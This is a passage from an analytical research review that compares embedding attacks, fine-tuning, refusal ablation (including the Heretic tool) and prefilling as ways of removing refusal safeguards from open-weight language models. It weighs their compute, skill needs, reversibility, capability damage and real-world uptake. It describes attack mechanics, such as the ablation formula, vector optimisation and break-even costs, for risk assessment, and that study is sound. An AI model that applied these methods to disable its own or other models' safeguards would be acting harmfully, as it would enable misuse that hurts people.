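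The embedding attack behaved more like the text attacks. Across the 65 models, it tended to succeed and fail on the same models as they did. Che and colleagues also found that three patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in how the 11 attacks performed. The most important pattern separated fine-tuning on relevant data from all the other attacks, including the embedding attack. This fits Petrov and colleagues' theory that extra vectors can bring out behaviour a model already has but are less flexible than a weight change.

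For each model, they then compared the better of two fine-tuning attacks with the best of the five text attacks. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of the 65 models. It also did at least as well on 60 of them against private text attacks from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, a talk about the study, Casper (2025) argued that fine-tuning is as good as or better than any other known way of drawing out a harmful capability. He is also a co-author of TamperBench, so the two later studies are not fully independent.

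The figure of 64 out of 65 covers text attacks, so it doesn't show a direct win over embedding attacks. The embedding attack was also restricted to changes of limited size to the vectors of a fixed instruction before each question, whereas Schwinn and colleagues added new vectors and put no limit on how far they could change. An unrestricted attack might have recovered more. In the Harry Potter test, an embedding attack restored most of the lost accuracy, which suggests that this is sometimes possible.

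Che and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment on refusals. They took nine published variants of the same Llama model, eight trained to refuse and one trained to comply with anything, and scored the answers with a StrongREJECT grader. Fine-tuning on between 16 and 64 examples of harmful compliance beat the best of the five text attacks on every model except the one that already complied. With only nine models, they found no clear correlation between embedding attacks and text attacks. A private attack that spreads a request over several turns of conversation, made by the company Haize Labs, was generally stronger than their single-turn attacks, so fine-tuning does not always beat a good enough text attack.

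### Passes, memory and seconds

Che and colleagues counted each attack's forward passes, which compute the model's output, and backward passes, which compute the gradients.

| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, LoRA or all weights | 1–16 | 1–16 |
| Embedding attack | 600 | 600 |
| Attack on internal activations | 600 | 600 |
| Deleting unimportant weights | 224 | 0 |
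| Text search guided by gradients (two methods) | 2,560–25,600 | 10–50 |
| Text search without gradients (two methods) | 630–1,920 | 0 |
| Hand-written prompt | 0 | 0 |

By this count, the embedding attack needed at least 37 times as many passes as fine-tuning. However, some of the listed fine-tuning runs took 50 steps, more than the table allows for. Passes are also a poor measure of compute because one pass can process a short question or a batch of long documents. Sixteen fine-tuning steps, each on eight texts of up to 512 tokens, would process up to 65,536 tokens. If each of the 600 embedding passes processed one 150-token question, the total would be 90,000 tokens, less than 1.5 times the fine-tuning maximum.

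The iteration counts by Schwinn and colleagues have the same weakness, but they understate the embedding attack's compute relative to fine-tuning. The loss for a universal attack is an average over all the training requests. If each iteration used about 100 requests, nine iterations would take 900 passes through a request, while 50 fine-tuning steps with batches of 10 take 500 passes through a dialogue. The dialogues are longer, so the embedding attack may still have used less compute, but the gap would be much smaller than a comparison of nine iterations with 50 steps suggests.

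They also report that the attack needed significantly less memory than fine-tuning. Their figure is 25%, which could mean a quarter of the memory or a quarter less. By rough arithmetic, updating every weight of an 8-billion-parameter model with a standard optimiser takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 128 GB, because the computer has to store gradients and running averages as well as the weights. An embedding attack keeps the weights frozen at 2 bytes each, or 16 GB. LoRA also freezes them, and even the heavier LoRA in the previous section, with about 42 million trainable numbers, adds only about 0.7 GB. Both methods also need memory for activations, which depends on the batch size and the length of the text. An embedding attack on short requests may therefore use much less memory than LoRA on long dialogues, but mostly because the texts are shorter.

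Schwinn and colleagues report that individual embedding attacks took an average of 1.1 to 1.4 seconds on five models, compared with roughly 200 to 2,200 seconds for four kinds of text attack. The embedding times probably run only until the attack first succeeds, because the two hardened models took only slightly longer than the ordinary ones despite having a limit of 2,000 iterations instead of 200. An individual attack needed 9 iterations on average to get a compliant opening, or about 0.13 seconds per iteration. At that rate, a full run of 200 iterations would take around 27 seconds, plus the time to write and check 20 trial answers.

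Hossain and colleagues found that the embedding attack needed so much compute partly because of how TamperBench runs it. The attack works at inference time on the StrongREJECT requests, apparently with a new optimisation for each one, and takes 100 steps instead of stopping at the first success. Schwinn and colleagues instead compared fine-tuning with a universal attack, which an attacker optimises once. Fine-tuning also happens once, however many requests follow, but the compute for individual attacks grows with the number of requests, so the ratio of seven or eight partly reflects the size of the test set.

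### When fine-tuning becomes cheaper

Let F be the cost of a fine-tuning run, U the cost of optimising a universal embedding attack, c the cost of optimising an individual attack and g the cost of writing one answer. For n requests, the total costs are

fine-tuning: F + ng

universal embedding attack: U + ng

individual embedding attacks: n(c + g).

A universal attack is cheaper than fine-tuning for any number of requests if U is smaller than F, and for none if it is larger. Individual attacks start out cheaper and lose their advantage once n passes

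n* = F / c.

TamperBench can be used to estimate this number. If a run of individual attacks on m requests takes r times as much compute as fine-tuning, then mc = rF, so n* = m / r. TamperBench puts r at about 7 to 8. It doesn't specify how many requests a run covered, only that it used the StrongREJECT dataset, which has 313. The table therefore includes two smaller values of m as well as 313.

| Requests in one run (assumed) | Break-even if r = 7 | Break-even if r = 8 |
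|---|---|---|
| 60 | 9 | 8 |
| 100 | 14 | 13 |
| 313 | 45 | 39 |

If each run covered the full dataset, fine-tuning takes less total compute than the embedding attack after roughly 40 requests. That threshold could be lower if the reported compute includes evaluation common to both attacks, such as a general-knowledge test. For an attacker who repeated the whole search over settings, with 40 fine-tuning runs, it would rise to between about 1,570 and 1,790 requests. But an attacker can usually copy settings that worked for someone else.

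A rough count of operations gives a similar answer. For a model with P parameters, a forward pass takes about 2P arithmetic operations per token, and a backward pass through frozen weights takes about 2P more. This applies to LoRA as well as to embedding attacks. Suppose that a training example has 300 tokens, and that a request with its extra vectors and target opening has 80. If fine-tuning processes D examples in total and the embedding attack takes s steps per request, then

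n* = (D × 300) / (s × 80).

| Fine-tuning examples processed | Embedding steps per request | Break-even number of requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1,350, the size of the TamperBench training set | 100 | 51 |
| 500, as in 50 batches of 10 | 9 | 208 |
| 500, as in 50 batches of 10 | 200 | 9 |
| 64, as in the smaller runs by Che and colleagues | 100 | 2 |

The first row is close to the estimate from the reported compute figures, although the token counts are guesses and the match may be partly luck. The two middle rows show how much the comparison depends on stopping early. An attacker who checks the output often and stops at the first good answer might prefer individual attacks for up to a couple of hundred requests. If the attacker always runs 200 steps, fine-tuning takes less compute after nine requests.

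The newer attack in *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) runs in several rounds and gives more steps to the requests that have not yet succeeded. If nine requests in ten needed 10 steps and the tenth needed 200, the average would be 29 steps instead of 200 for every request, and the break-even point would rise about sevenfold. The attack also changes the request's own vectors instead of adding new ones, and leaves the visible text unchanged. In the paper's experiments, the answers stayed on topic for the large majority of requests, although according to the paper, earlier work implicitly assumed that such changes would destroy the request's meaning.

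The difference in dollar cost hardly matters for models of this size. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,350 examples of 300 tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations. A data-centre GPU that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second, about a third of the peak speed of the A100 chips that Schwinn and colleagues used, would finish in a little over two minutes. At a rental price of $2 an hour, one run would cost about 7 cents and forty would cost around $3, excluding evaluation. Real runs also spend time loading the model and moving data, so these figures are too low, but almost anyone could afford fine-tuning even at ten times the cost.

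The hypothetical attacker in the first section could not afford $40 for fine-tuning. Such an attacker would be rare for a model with 8 billion parameters, because someone with $10 can pay for either method. The embedding attack's lower computing cost alone therefore adds very little risk beyond fine-tuning. The saving might matter more to researchers, who repeat an attack across dozens of models.

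Refusal ablation may take less compute than both. Arditi and colleagues computed their candidate directions from 256 instructions, with one forward pass each and no backward passes. At 30 tokens per instruction, that is about 15,000P operations, half as many as one individual attack with 100 steps. Choosing the best candidate takes considerably more compute, but the attacker does it only once.

### Larger models and reasoning models

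The direct comparisons all used models with at most 8 billion parameters. Schwinn and colleagues tried individual embedding attacks on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and again reached a success rate of 100%, but they had no fine-tuned version for comparison. Hossain and colleagues extended their benchmark to models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, but only for fine-tuning. Both methods can break models of this size, but the evidence doesn't show which works better.

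Model size alone should not change the break-even point much. With the same data and number of steps, both F and c grow roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so their ratio stays about the same. The 7-cent fine-tuning run would cost about 60 cents on a 70-billion-parameter model. Memory is a bigger obstacle, since the weights alone take up 140 GB at 2 bytes each, so the attacker needs several GPUs to hold them. An embedding attack needs the same GPUs because it also runs the whole model forwards and backwards.

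The comparison changes more for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. Generating a token takes about 2P operations, so a 500-token answer takes about 1,000P. An individual attack with 100 steps on 80 tokens takes 32,000P, 32 times as much as the answer. If the model first writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, that takes 20,000P, and the attack takes only 1.6 times as much as the reasoning. The extra compute per request would then matter less to an attacker choosing between the two methods.

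Embedding attacks may also be less reliable on reasoning models. They usually target only the opening of the response, and a reasoning model can generate thousands of tokens before its answer, during which it may revert to refusing. The attacker could target the start of the reasoning, but the model could still revert later. Prefilling the final answer would skip the reasoning, but may lose the accuracy that reasoning provides. Fine-tuning can train the reasoning and the answer together, so it may have an advantage on these models that comparisons on smaller, older models would not show.

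## How much skill does each route take, and which do people use?

Almost anyone can afford to attack a model with 8 billion parameters, so an attacker is more likely to lack skill than money. An embedding attack could still add risk if it were easier than the alternatives, but it is probably the hardest of the five routes in the table. The table assumes that the person can already run the model.

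| Route | Skill | Preparation | Extra equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloading an altered model | Finding one | None | None |
| Prefilling | Editing the start of an answer | One sentence | None |
| Refusal ablation with an automated tool | Running a command-line program | None | Usually a graphics card |
| Fine-tuning | Using training software and checking the result | A dataset, possibly a public one | More memory, or a rented service |
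| Embedding attack | Writing or adapting optimisation code | Target openings, plus sample requests for a universal attack | Memory for gradients, and software that accepts vectors |

Prefilling takes very little skill. In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) included it in their tests of a defence against refusal ablation because it is inexpensive and widely available.

People who fine-tune a model no longer need to make their own dataset, because many suitable ones already exist. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied "uncensored" models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models, and found 559 datasets for producing them. Of these, 398 contained harmful material, and the other 161 were ordinary conversations without refusals or ethical caveats. According to their descriptions, 451 models were trained with public tools that make training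 quicker or cheaper. Hugging Face also offers a service that trains a model on a chosen dataset. Of the 562 models whose descriptions gave the type of training, 523 used LoRA or another method that trains only a small set of numbers instead of updating every weight.

### Software that accepts vectors

An embedding attack has two stages that need different software. To find the vectors, the attacker needs gradients, so they have to load the model in a framework built for training, even though the weights stay frozen. To use the vectors, they need a program that accepts them as input. Programs for chatting with a model at home generally take text and sometimes images.

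vLLM, a widely used program for running models, has an option that lets a request mix text with vectors of the right length (*Prompt Embedding Inputs*). The option is off by default, and the documentation advises turning it on only for trusted users, because vectors of the wrong shape can crash the program. NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* describes the same feature and some ordinary uses for it, such as storing the embeddings of frequent prompts and keeping sensitive text off the server. Anyone who runs vLLM on their own machine can turn the option on, so finding the vectors is the greater obstacle.

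An attacker can also avoid special software in the second stage by adding the vectors to the model's embedding table as new tokens. Any program that can load the modified model and tokenizer would then accept the attack as text.

### Heretic

Refusal ablation once took some expertise as well. Labonne's tutorial *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration* (June 2024) included working code, but readers still had to run it and choose sensible settings. Weidmann's *Heretic* (2025) automates those choices. According to its documentation, users don't need to understand transformers as long as they can run a command-line program.

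Heretic repeatedly ablates the model with different directions, layers and strengths, and scores each attempt in two ways. It counts refusals of harmful prompts, and it measures the damage to ordinary behaviour by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence on harmless ones. If p is the original model's probability for a token and q the altered model's, the divergence is

D = Σ p log(p / q),

summed over all possible first tokens of the answer. It is 0 if nothing has changed. If the original model was split 50–50 between two tokens and the altered one is split 71–29, it is about 0.1.

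In Weidmann's own test on a Gemma 3 model with 12 billion parameters, Heretic cut refusals from 97 to 3 in 100, with a divergence of 0.16. Two manually modified versions also refused 3 times, but had divergences of 0.45 and 1.04. Heretic takes about 45 minutes to process an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an RTX 3090, a gaming graphics card.

Many people began using Heretic as soon as it was released. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a census of Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026, found no models made with Heretic in October 2025 and 132 in November, more than half of that month's new uncensored models. The average number of new uncensored models rose from about 89 a month in the 22 months before the release to about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The number of people and groups making them grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

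Heretic probably doesn't explain the whole increase. It accounted for about 54% of new models, which leaves around 155 a month from other methods, well above the earlier 89. Some of these may be unlabelled Heretic models, though, because 21% of the original uncensored models in the census had no indication of how they were made.

### Does ablation still work on newer models?

Developers could make this route harder by training refusals that survive ablation. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) tested whether newer models resist ablation better, using five pairs of older and newer releases. The study partly responded to the developer of Arbitrary-Rank Ablation (ARA), who had argued that methods based on a refusal direction increasingly fail on the latest models. ARA instead computes a rank-50 update to each chosen weight matrix so that the matrix's outputs for harmful prompts resemble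 its outputs for harmless ones. This makes it somewhat closer to LoRA fine-tuning, but it still needs no examples of harmful answers.

Young used Heretic 2.0 to run ARA and three direction-based methods on every model, plus a fourth direction-based method on the smallest pair of models. Young ran 100 trials of each method on each model, kept the trial with the fewest refusals among those with a divergence of at most 0.1, and tested the resulting model on 972 other harmful prompts. The table shows the percentage of these prompts that each model refused, as judged automatically by WildGuard, with the older release first. The third column averages the direction-based methods, and the last gives the result of the most successful method for each model.

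| Older → newer model | Unaltered | Direction-based methods | ARA | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B → Qwen3.8-27B | 76.8 → 89.9 | 31.3 → 42.1 | 6.1 → 40.4 | 3.9 → 14.0 |
| Gemma-2-27B → Gemma-4-31B | 88.3 → 89.3 | 61.4 → 66.1 | 26.6 → 0.6 | 26.6 → 0.6 |
| OLMo-2-32B → Olmo-3.1-32B | 83.2 → 84.1 | 21.5 → 58.3 | 13.3 → 10.8 | 3.6 → 10.8 |
| Mistral Small 2409 → 3.2 | 55.7 → 73.6 | 14.5 → 13.2 | 4.9 → 4.2 | 3.7 → 4.0 |
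| Qwen2.5-7B → Qwen3.5-4B | 72.1 → 88.5 | 24.8 → 42.1 | 4.7 → 18.9 | 4.7 → 18.0 |

The direction-based methods did much worse on the newer Olmo model, as ARA's developer would predict, but there was no general trend. ARA did far better on the newer Gemma and far worse on the newer Qwen. Many of the differences could be due to chance. When Young repeated the searches on the smallest pair with a different random seed, refusal rates changed by a median of 9.4 percentage points and by as much as 25.2, and the gap between the two models under ARA disappeared. Young ran only one search per method on the larger models. The rise in refusals for Olmo was the only difference between releases that exceeded this noise under both of Young's estimates of it.

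An attacker can try every method, so the last column matters most to them. On each of the five newer models, at least one method left the model refusing 18% of the prompts or fewer. These figures slightly overstate an attacker's success, because the best method was chosen after seeing the test results. But the wrong method could fail completely. The simplest direction-based method left Gemma-4-31B refusing 90.1% of the prompts, slightly more than the unaltered model.

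Young also tested eight altered models that other people had put online, and these refused 6.4% of the prompts on average. A public copy of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4%, and one of Olmo-3.1-32B refused 0.7%. For these two models, downloading the right copy would have led to fewer refusals than running any of the four methods as Young did. The altered copy of Qwen3.8-27B was available within a few months of the model's release, since the model dates from August 2026 and Young's study from November.

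However, not every response without a refusal is harmful. A separate classifier labeled only about three quarters of such responses from the larger ablated models as harmful.

### Altered models in circulation

Estimates of the number of altered models vary because researchers count different things:

| Source | Date | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Uncensored models, including compressed copies | 11,598 |
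| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Original uncensored models | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Compressed copies of them | 8,164 |
| Weidmann | May 2026 | Models that users made with Heretic and published | "well over 3000" |

A March 2026 copy of the Heretic page on Weidmann's GitHub account, p-e-w, put the last figure at well over 1,000. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models...* (Stokel-Walker, November 2026) reported that in July the site hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic".

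The "uncensored" models that Lin and colleagues found averaged 15,461 downloads each, which implies about 179 million in total. But their definition of "uncensored" includes models that never had refusal training. Five of the ten most downloaded are base models of this kind: the first Mistral 7B, GPT-J and three versions of GPT-Neo. Together they account for about 50 million downloads, more than a quarter of the total. People download base models for many reasons, and a download count doesn't show how many people used a model or what they did with it.

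People seem to have moved from fine-tuning to refusal ablation, the easier method, after someone automated it. Lin and colleagues attributed 1,620 models to training or fine-tuning and 548 to refusal ablation. By early 2026, the automated ablation tool Heretic alone produced more than half of the new originals in the 10a Labs census.

A randomly chosen uncensored model is less reliable than the copies Young tested. Lin and colleagues gave 55 harmful prompts to each of 84 uncensored models and 22 ordinary ones. The uncensored models answered 69% of the prompts without a refusal phrase, compared with 23% for the ordinary models. An embedding attack that succeeds almost every time would beat the average uncensored model, but an attacker can try several models or follow other users' recommendations to find a better one.

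### Evidence of real-world use

Lin and colleagues identified 52 web services that used these models, mostly for sexual role-play, though ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. They also found 32 listings on three underground forums that mentioned uncensored models. Twenty promoted applications. In the other 12, skilled users explained how to build a private alternative to commercial criminal chatbots, and one shared a script for doing so.

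10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub and used a language model to classify them, labeling 411 as explicitly malicious. That figure is rough because nobody checked the model's accuracy against human labels. It also doesn't measure how many crimes people committed with the software.

Neither study lists embedding attacks among the methods it found, which is decent evidence that people rarely use them to make models for others. It is poor evidence about private use, because both studies mainly searched for altered models and for applications that mention them. Someone who ran an embedding attack at home would leave the published model unchanged and have no reason to upload anything. Lin and colleagues searched the forums for the names of uncensored models, so they could easily have missed discussion of attacks on an ordinary one. Private fine-tuning would be just as hard to detect with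 these searches.

Private use is probably rare, however, because anyone who can write the optimisation code for an embedding attack could also run Heretic or download its output, and would usually not need the harder method.

### The easiest route and the skilled packager

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards. If unskilled attackers take the easiest route that works, embedding attacks may not add risk from them. The history of GitHub applications gives this some support. Developers published about 30 a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The acceleration began before Heretic appeared, and 10a Labs links it to Ollama, a program that downloads and runs a model with a single command. Documentation for 43% of the applications mentions Ollama, compared with 14% for direct downloads from Hugging Face.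 This is only a correlation, but it suggests that convenience mattered more than the supply of altered models.

However, a difficult attack can become easy to use once a skilled person packages it for everyone else. Refusal ablation went from a research finding to a one-command program in about a year and a half. A universal embedding attack would also be easy to package. The 20 vectors in the earlier example would take up about 164 kilobytes at 2 bytes per number, compared with 16 gigabytes for a full copy of the altered model. An individual attack would be harder to package because the user's computer has to run a new optimisation for every request, but Heretic already automates a much longer search.

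This reply is right about skill, but people can already download altered models. They would have little reason to use a packaged embedding attack unless it gave better answers or worked on models for which no good altered copy exists.

Large models are probably not such a gap, even though 41% of the repositories in the 10a Labs census contain models with only 3 to 8 billion parameters. Users don't need to own the hardware for a large model, because they can buy online access to an altered one. The company behind *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway* sells such access, including to a version of GLM-5.3, and markets it to security testers and safety teams, among others. A model whose safeguards survive both ablation and fine-tuning would be a more plausible gap. Nobody could use those methods to publish a good altered copy, so a small file of vectors might be the easiest route left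 apart from prefilling.

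## Can each change be undone, and what does it do to the model?

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can undo any change to it, because they can keep the original file or download it again. The routes differ in how quickly someone can switch back, what they would have to send someone else to share the change, and how much of its ability the model keeps. The table uses the 8-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples, stored at 2 bytes per number, and assumes the recipient already has the original.

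| Change | How to undo it | What another person needs | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding attack, 20 vectors | Leave the vectors out | The vectors | 164 KB |
| Refusal ablation at run time | Stop subtracting the direction | The direction | 8 KB |
| LoRA, rank 8 or rank 16 | Detach the adapter | The adapter | 7 MB or 84 MB |
| Refusal ablation written into the weights | Reload the original | Usually the whole altered model | 16 GB |
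| Full fine-tuning | Reload the original | The whole altered model | 16 GB |

### Switching back

An embedding attack doesn't change the weights, so it ends when the attacker starts a conversation without the vectors. A LoRA adapter is nearly as easy to remove. As long as the matrices B and A stay in a separate file, the model computes with W + BA when the adapter is attached and with W when it isn't. If someone merges the adapter into the weights, subtracting BA later recovers the original weights only approximately, because of rounding. In bfloat16, a common 2-byte format, 1 + 0.003 rounds to 1, and then subtracting 0.003 gives about 0.996.

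Writing an ablation into the weights, W′ = W − r̂r̂ᵀW, removes everything that the matrix W writes along the refusal direction r̂. Matrices that differ only along r̂ become identical, so W can't be recovered from W′ and r̂ alone. But recovering it takes only one more row of numbers, r̂ᵀW, for each edited matrix, and an attacker who saved that row can add r̂(r̂ᵀW) back to W′. Young's set-up kept the edits reversible for most of the process, since it held each one in a LoRA adapter during the search and merged it into a standalone model only at the end.

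Full fine-tuning changes every weight and leaves no short record of what it changed, so the practical way to undo it is to reload the original weights.

Fast switching reduces the memory an attacker needs. With a detachable change, one loaded copy of the model can handle ordinary requests in its original state and harmful ones in its altered state. Keeping both an original and a permanently altered model loaded takes twice the memory, or 280 GB instead of 140 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model. But LoRA and run-time ablation offer the same saving, so this isn't a reason to prefer an embedding attack.

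Jailbreak-tuning can in principle alter a model's weights permanently so that it complies with harmful requests only when the prompt contains a trained phrase. However, Hossain and colleagues trained only on harmful examples, so their data did not teach the model to keep refusing when the phrase was absent.

An attacker can also combine detachable changes, for example by attaching optimised vectors to an ablated model that still refuses some requests. The combination might work on requests where each method fails alone, but the direct comparisons did not include it.

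The developer gains nothing from the fact that a change can be undone. Some defences repair a model after harmful fine-tuning, but Hossain and colleagues point out that these defences need someone with central control over the fine-tuning. Nobody has that control once people can copy and adapt the weights freely.

### Passing a change on

A file of vectors is easy to send but works with few models. Each vector has d numbers, where d is the target model's embedding dimension, in the notation of *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026). A model with a different d cannot process the vectors. Even in another model with the same d, they would probably have little useful effect, because that model has learned its own embedding table and weights. They may still work on a lightly fine-tuned copy of the original target.

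The recipient also needs software that accepts vectors, or a modified embedding table and tokenizer. Converting the vectors to text doesn't remove this requirement. When Schwinn and colleagues replaced each optimised vector with the nearest real token, the resulting text was not an effective attack. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* uses a penalty to keep each vector close to its original token, so the conversion returns exactly the original request.

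An altered checkpoint (a complete set of saved weights) runs in any program that supports the original model. This advantage over a file of vectors probably matters more to most recipients than the difference in size. A LoRA adapter falls between the two. It works with only one base model, but many common programs can load it.

The disadvantage of a public checkpoint is that others can identify it. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) compared two official models with ablated copies by hashing every weight file. A hash is a short code computed from a file that changes if any bit of the file changes. A hub could use hashes to find and delete exact copies of a known altered model. Downloaded copies would remain, and anyone could avoid an exact match by compressing the model or changing a single number. An embedding attack leaves the original hash intact, so inspecting the weights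 cannot reveal it, but the same is true of run-time ablation and a separate LoRA adapter.

Shared checkpoints can also have faults unrelated to refusals. One of the ablated models that Fafuła downloaded came with an outdated chat template, the file that arranges messages into the format a model expects. The template garbled the system prompt, so Fafuła had to discard all the results from that model and collect them again.

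### Damage from fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can destroy much of a model's ability if the attacker cares only about compliance. Hossain and colleagues searched for the settings that gave the highest StrongREJECT score, with no limit on lost ability. Under full fine-tuning, the best settings made Qwen3-8B look very dangerous by that measure, but cut its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, from 59% to 18%. Guessing would score roughly 10%, since questions have up to ten answer options.

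This is why the main results limit the loss in MMLU-Pro score to 10%, which keeps Qwen3-8B above about 53%. Effective attacks exist within that limit for every model tested, so an attack can work without severely damaging the model. Raising the limit to 20% made the attacked models even more harmful, especially Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B.

The limit is a reasonable but imperfect filter. When MMLU-Pro scores fell by at least 10%, scores on four tests of instruction-following, conversation, maths and coding also fell by at least 10% in 79–89% of cases. A test of practical biology research skills showed no such link, so a model could pass the filter and still have lost ability that matters for a biological threat. The MMLU-Pro scores were also based on only 560 questions, which gives a standard error of about 2 percentage points for a score near 53%, so a model close to the limit could land on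 either side by chance.

The small jailbreak tax that Nikolić and colleagues measured for fine-tuning supports the same conclusion, but they trained on ordinary questions with correct answers, which should help preserve ability. Training on a small set of badly written harmful answers might reduce ability more.

### Damage from ablation

Deleting one direction out of thousands sounds harmless, but the direction an attacker finds may overlap with others that the model uses for ordinary work. *Surgical Refusal Ablation* (2026) suggests that it shares components with grammar, coding and maths. Suppose that some ability uses a direction c of length 1. After the ablation, the part of c that still points along c is

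1 − (r̂ᵀc)².

If the two directions overlap by r̂ᵀc = 0.3, the ablation weakens that signal by 9%, and an overlap of 0.7 raises this to 49%. The ablation happens at every layer, so later layers receive the weakened signal, although they may partly compensate.

The measured damage is usually small. Young ran five tests of knowledge, maths, instruction-following and coding on 42 ablated models, and the average score changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 percentage points. Scores on some individual tests fell further, and one model lost 13.2 points on a coding test.

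A more thorough ablation did far more damage to one model. Gemma-4-31B rescales its layers' output in a way that leaves part of the refusal direction in place after the usual edit. When Young corrected for this, the share of harmful prompts that the model refused fell by a further 19.9 points, but its average ability fell 21.4 points below the original's. Its score on HumanEval, a coding test, fell 53 points. With the same correction, OLMo-2-32B's scores fell 8.1 points on average.

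Heretic measures damage by first-token divergence, but Young found essentially no correlation between that measure and lost ability (−0.03). The correlation was −0.48 when divergence was averaged over whole answers to harmless prompts. The difference makes sense because a broken program can begin with a normal first word. Someone who looks only at Heretic's scores may therefore end up with a worse model than they think.

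The effect also varies between tasks. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) used Heretic on models built for military work. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell by up to 21.8%, while scores on grade-school maths showed no statistically significant loss. At one level of ablation, the score on one military test hardly changed, while the score on another fell by 16.2%.

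Ability tests can miss changes in how a model makes decisions. Fafuła asked two models and their ablated copies to predict whether 60 Polish shares would rise or fall in each of 18 weeks, making each prediction five times. The original models never refused the task, so there were no refusals to remove. The table shows how the ablated copies differed from the originals.

| Measure | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3 30B |
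|---|---|---|
| Predictions that the share would rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Words of doubt per 100 words of self-criticism | −0.95 | −2.17 |
| Predictions for one week ahead, not two or four | −0.24 points | −42.0 points |

The ablated models were more optimistic but no better at predicting the market. Fafuła had registered the optimism hypothesis in advance, and the difference was positive in 16 of the 18 weeks for each model, so it is unlikely to be chance. Fafuła also stresses that the models' stated confidence moved in opposite directions, but the change in Gemma is too small to matter much in practice.

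It is less clear whether removing refusals caused the shift. Both ablated copies came from the same uploader, whose exact procedure isn't public, and some other step in that procedure could have contributed. The test also covered only one kind of task, in Polish. A bias towards rising share prices hardly matters to someone who wants an answer to a forbidden question. It matters more to people who build ordinary products on ablated models, but they could avoid it by using the original model for tasks it doesn't refuse.

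### Answers under an embedding attack

An embedding attack does no lasting damage because it leaves the model's weights unchanged, but the answers may still be worse while the attack's vectors are in the input. Any loss in quality has to be measured with the vectors present, since testing the model without them would show none.

Schwinn and colleagues measured perplexity, which shows how predictable a text is to a language model. For an answer of m tokens to which the model assigns probabilities q₁ to qₘ, it is

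exp(−(1/m) Σⱼ log qⱼ).

Perplexity is 2 if every token has a probability of 0.5, and 10 if every token has a probability of 0.1. Random strings of words have very high perplexity. On every model tested, answers had lower perplexity with the attack than without it, and the difference was largest for Mistral.

The perplexity result is good evidence that the attack does not produce gibberish, but weak evidence of quality, because fluent falsehoods and endlessly repeated sentences can also have low perplexity. The original models also often refuse where the attacked ones comply, so part of the difference in perplexity may reflect how predictable refusals are compared with instructions.

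The results for a newer attack in *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* offer some reassurance. The paper scored answers with language-model judges as well as a search for refusal phrases. The judges rejected repetitive text and empty headings that the search had counted as successes, but the attack still beat its competitors on the judges' scores. However, the judges assessed only whether answers were harmful and did not check their facts.

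Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that their attack might make a model hallucinate more. A model that has just written "Sure, the answer is" has to continue with something, even if it doesn't have the answer.

Their Harry Potter test did check facts, but it allowed 20 attempts per question. Sampling 100 varied answers per question from the same altered model, without any vectors, reached 27.8%, only about two questions short of the best attack. An attacker who doesn't know the answer also can't easily tell which of the 20 attempts is correct. In a second test, on invented facts that a model had learned and then unlearned, the attack raised the overlap with the correct answers from 0.28 or less to at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is stronger evidence that the attack recovers real information, but it also combines several attempts.

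Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relationship between how often an attack gets past a model's refusals and how much it reduces the model's accuracy. Two attacks that rewrite the prompt succeeded more than 99% of the time on Claude 3.5 Haiku, but accuracy on disguised maths problems fell by up to 26%.

Results from the closest text attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), hint that embedding attacks may do little damage to a model. GCG uses gradients to find a suffix of real tokens that makes the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing, so it works much like an embedding attack restricted to the vocabulary. Zhu and colleagues found that GCG barely reduced the accuracy of Claude models. However, they used a fixed suffix, which may have had no effect on those models. Vectors optimised against a particular model are much more likely to affect it.

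Researchers could use Nikolić and colleagues' method to settle the question with fairly little effort. They would take a model trained to refuse maths, attack it separately with optimised vectors, fine-tuning and ablation, and compare the accuracy of the first answer each attack produces. They should also test the prefilled opening without the vectors, to separate the effects of the two. The test should include difficult problems as well as simple recall, since Zhu and colleagues found that text attacks reduced accuracy by 21.8% on the benchmark that needed the most reasoning and by 12.0% on the one that needed the least. None of the embedding-attack studies discussed here has made this comparison, so there is no good estimate of how many of their compliant answers an attacker could use.

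## Do embedding attacks matter when fine-tuning is blocked?

In the first section's example, a safeguard that held fine-tuning to 20 usable answers raised the marginal risk of embedding attacks from 0 to 55. This is the most plausible way for embedding attacks to add real risk, but only if the safeguard stops fine-tuning in practice and the easier routes, refusal ablation and prefilling, also fail. Both conditions are doubtful for the safeguards published so far.

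### How TAR and SEAM resist fine-tuning

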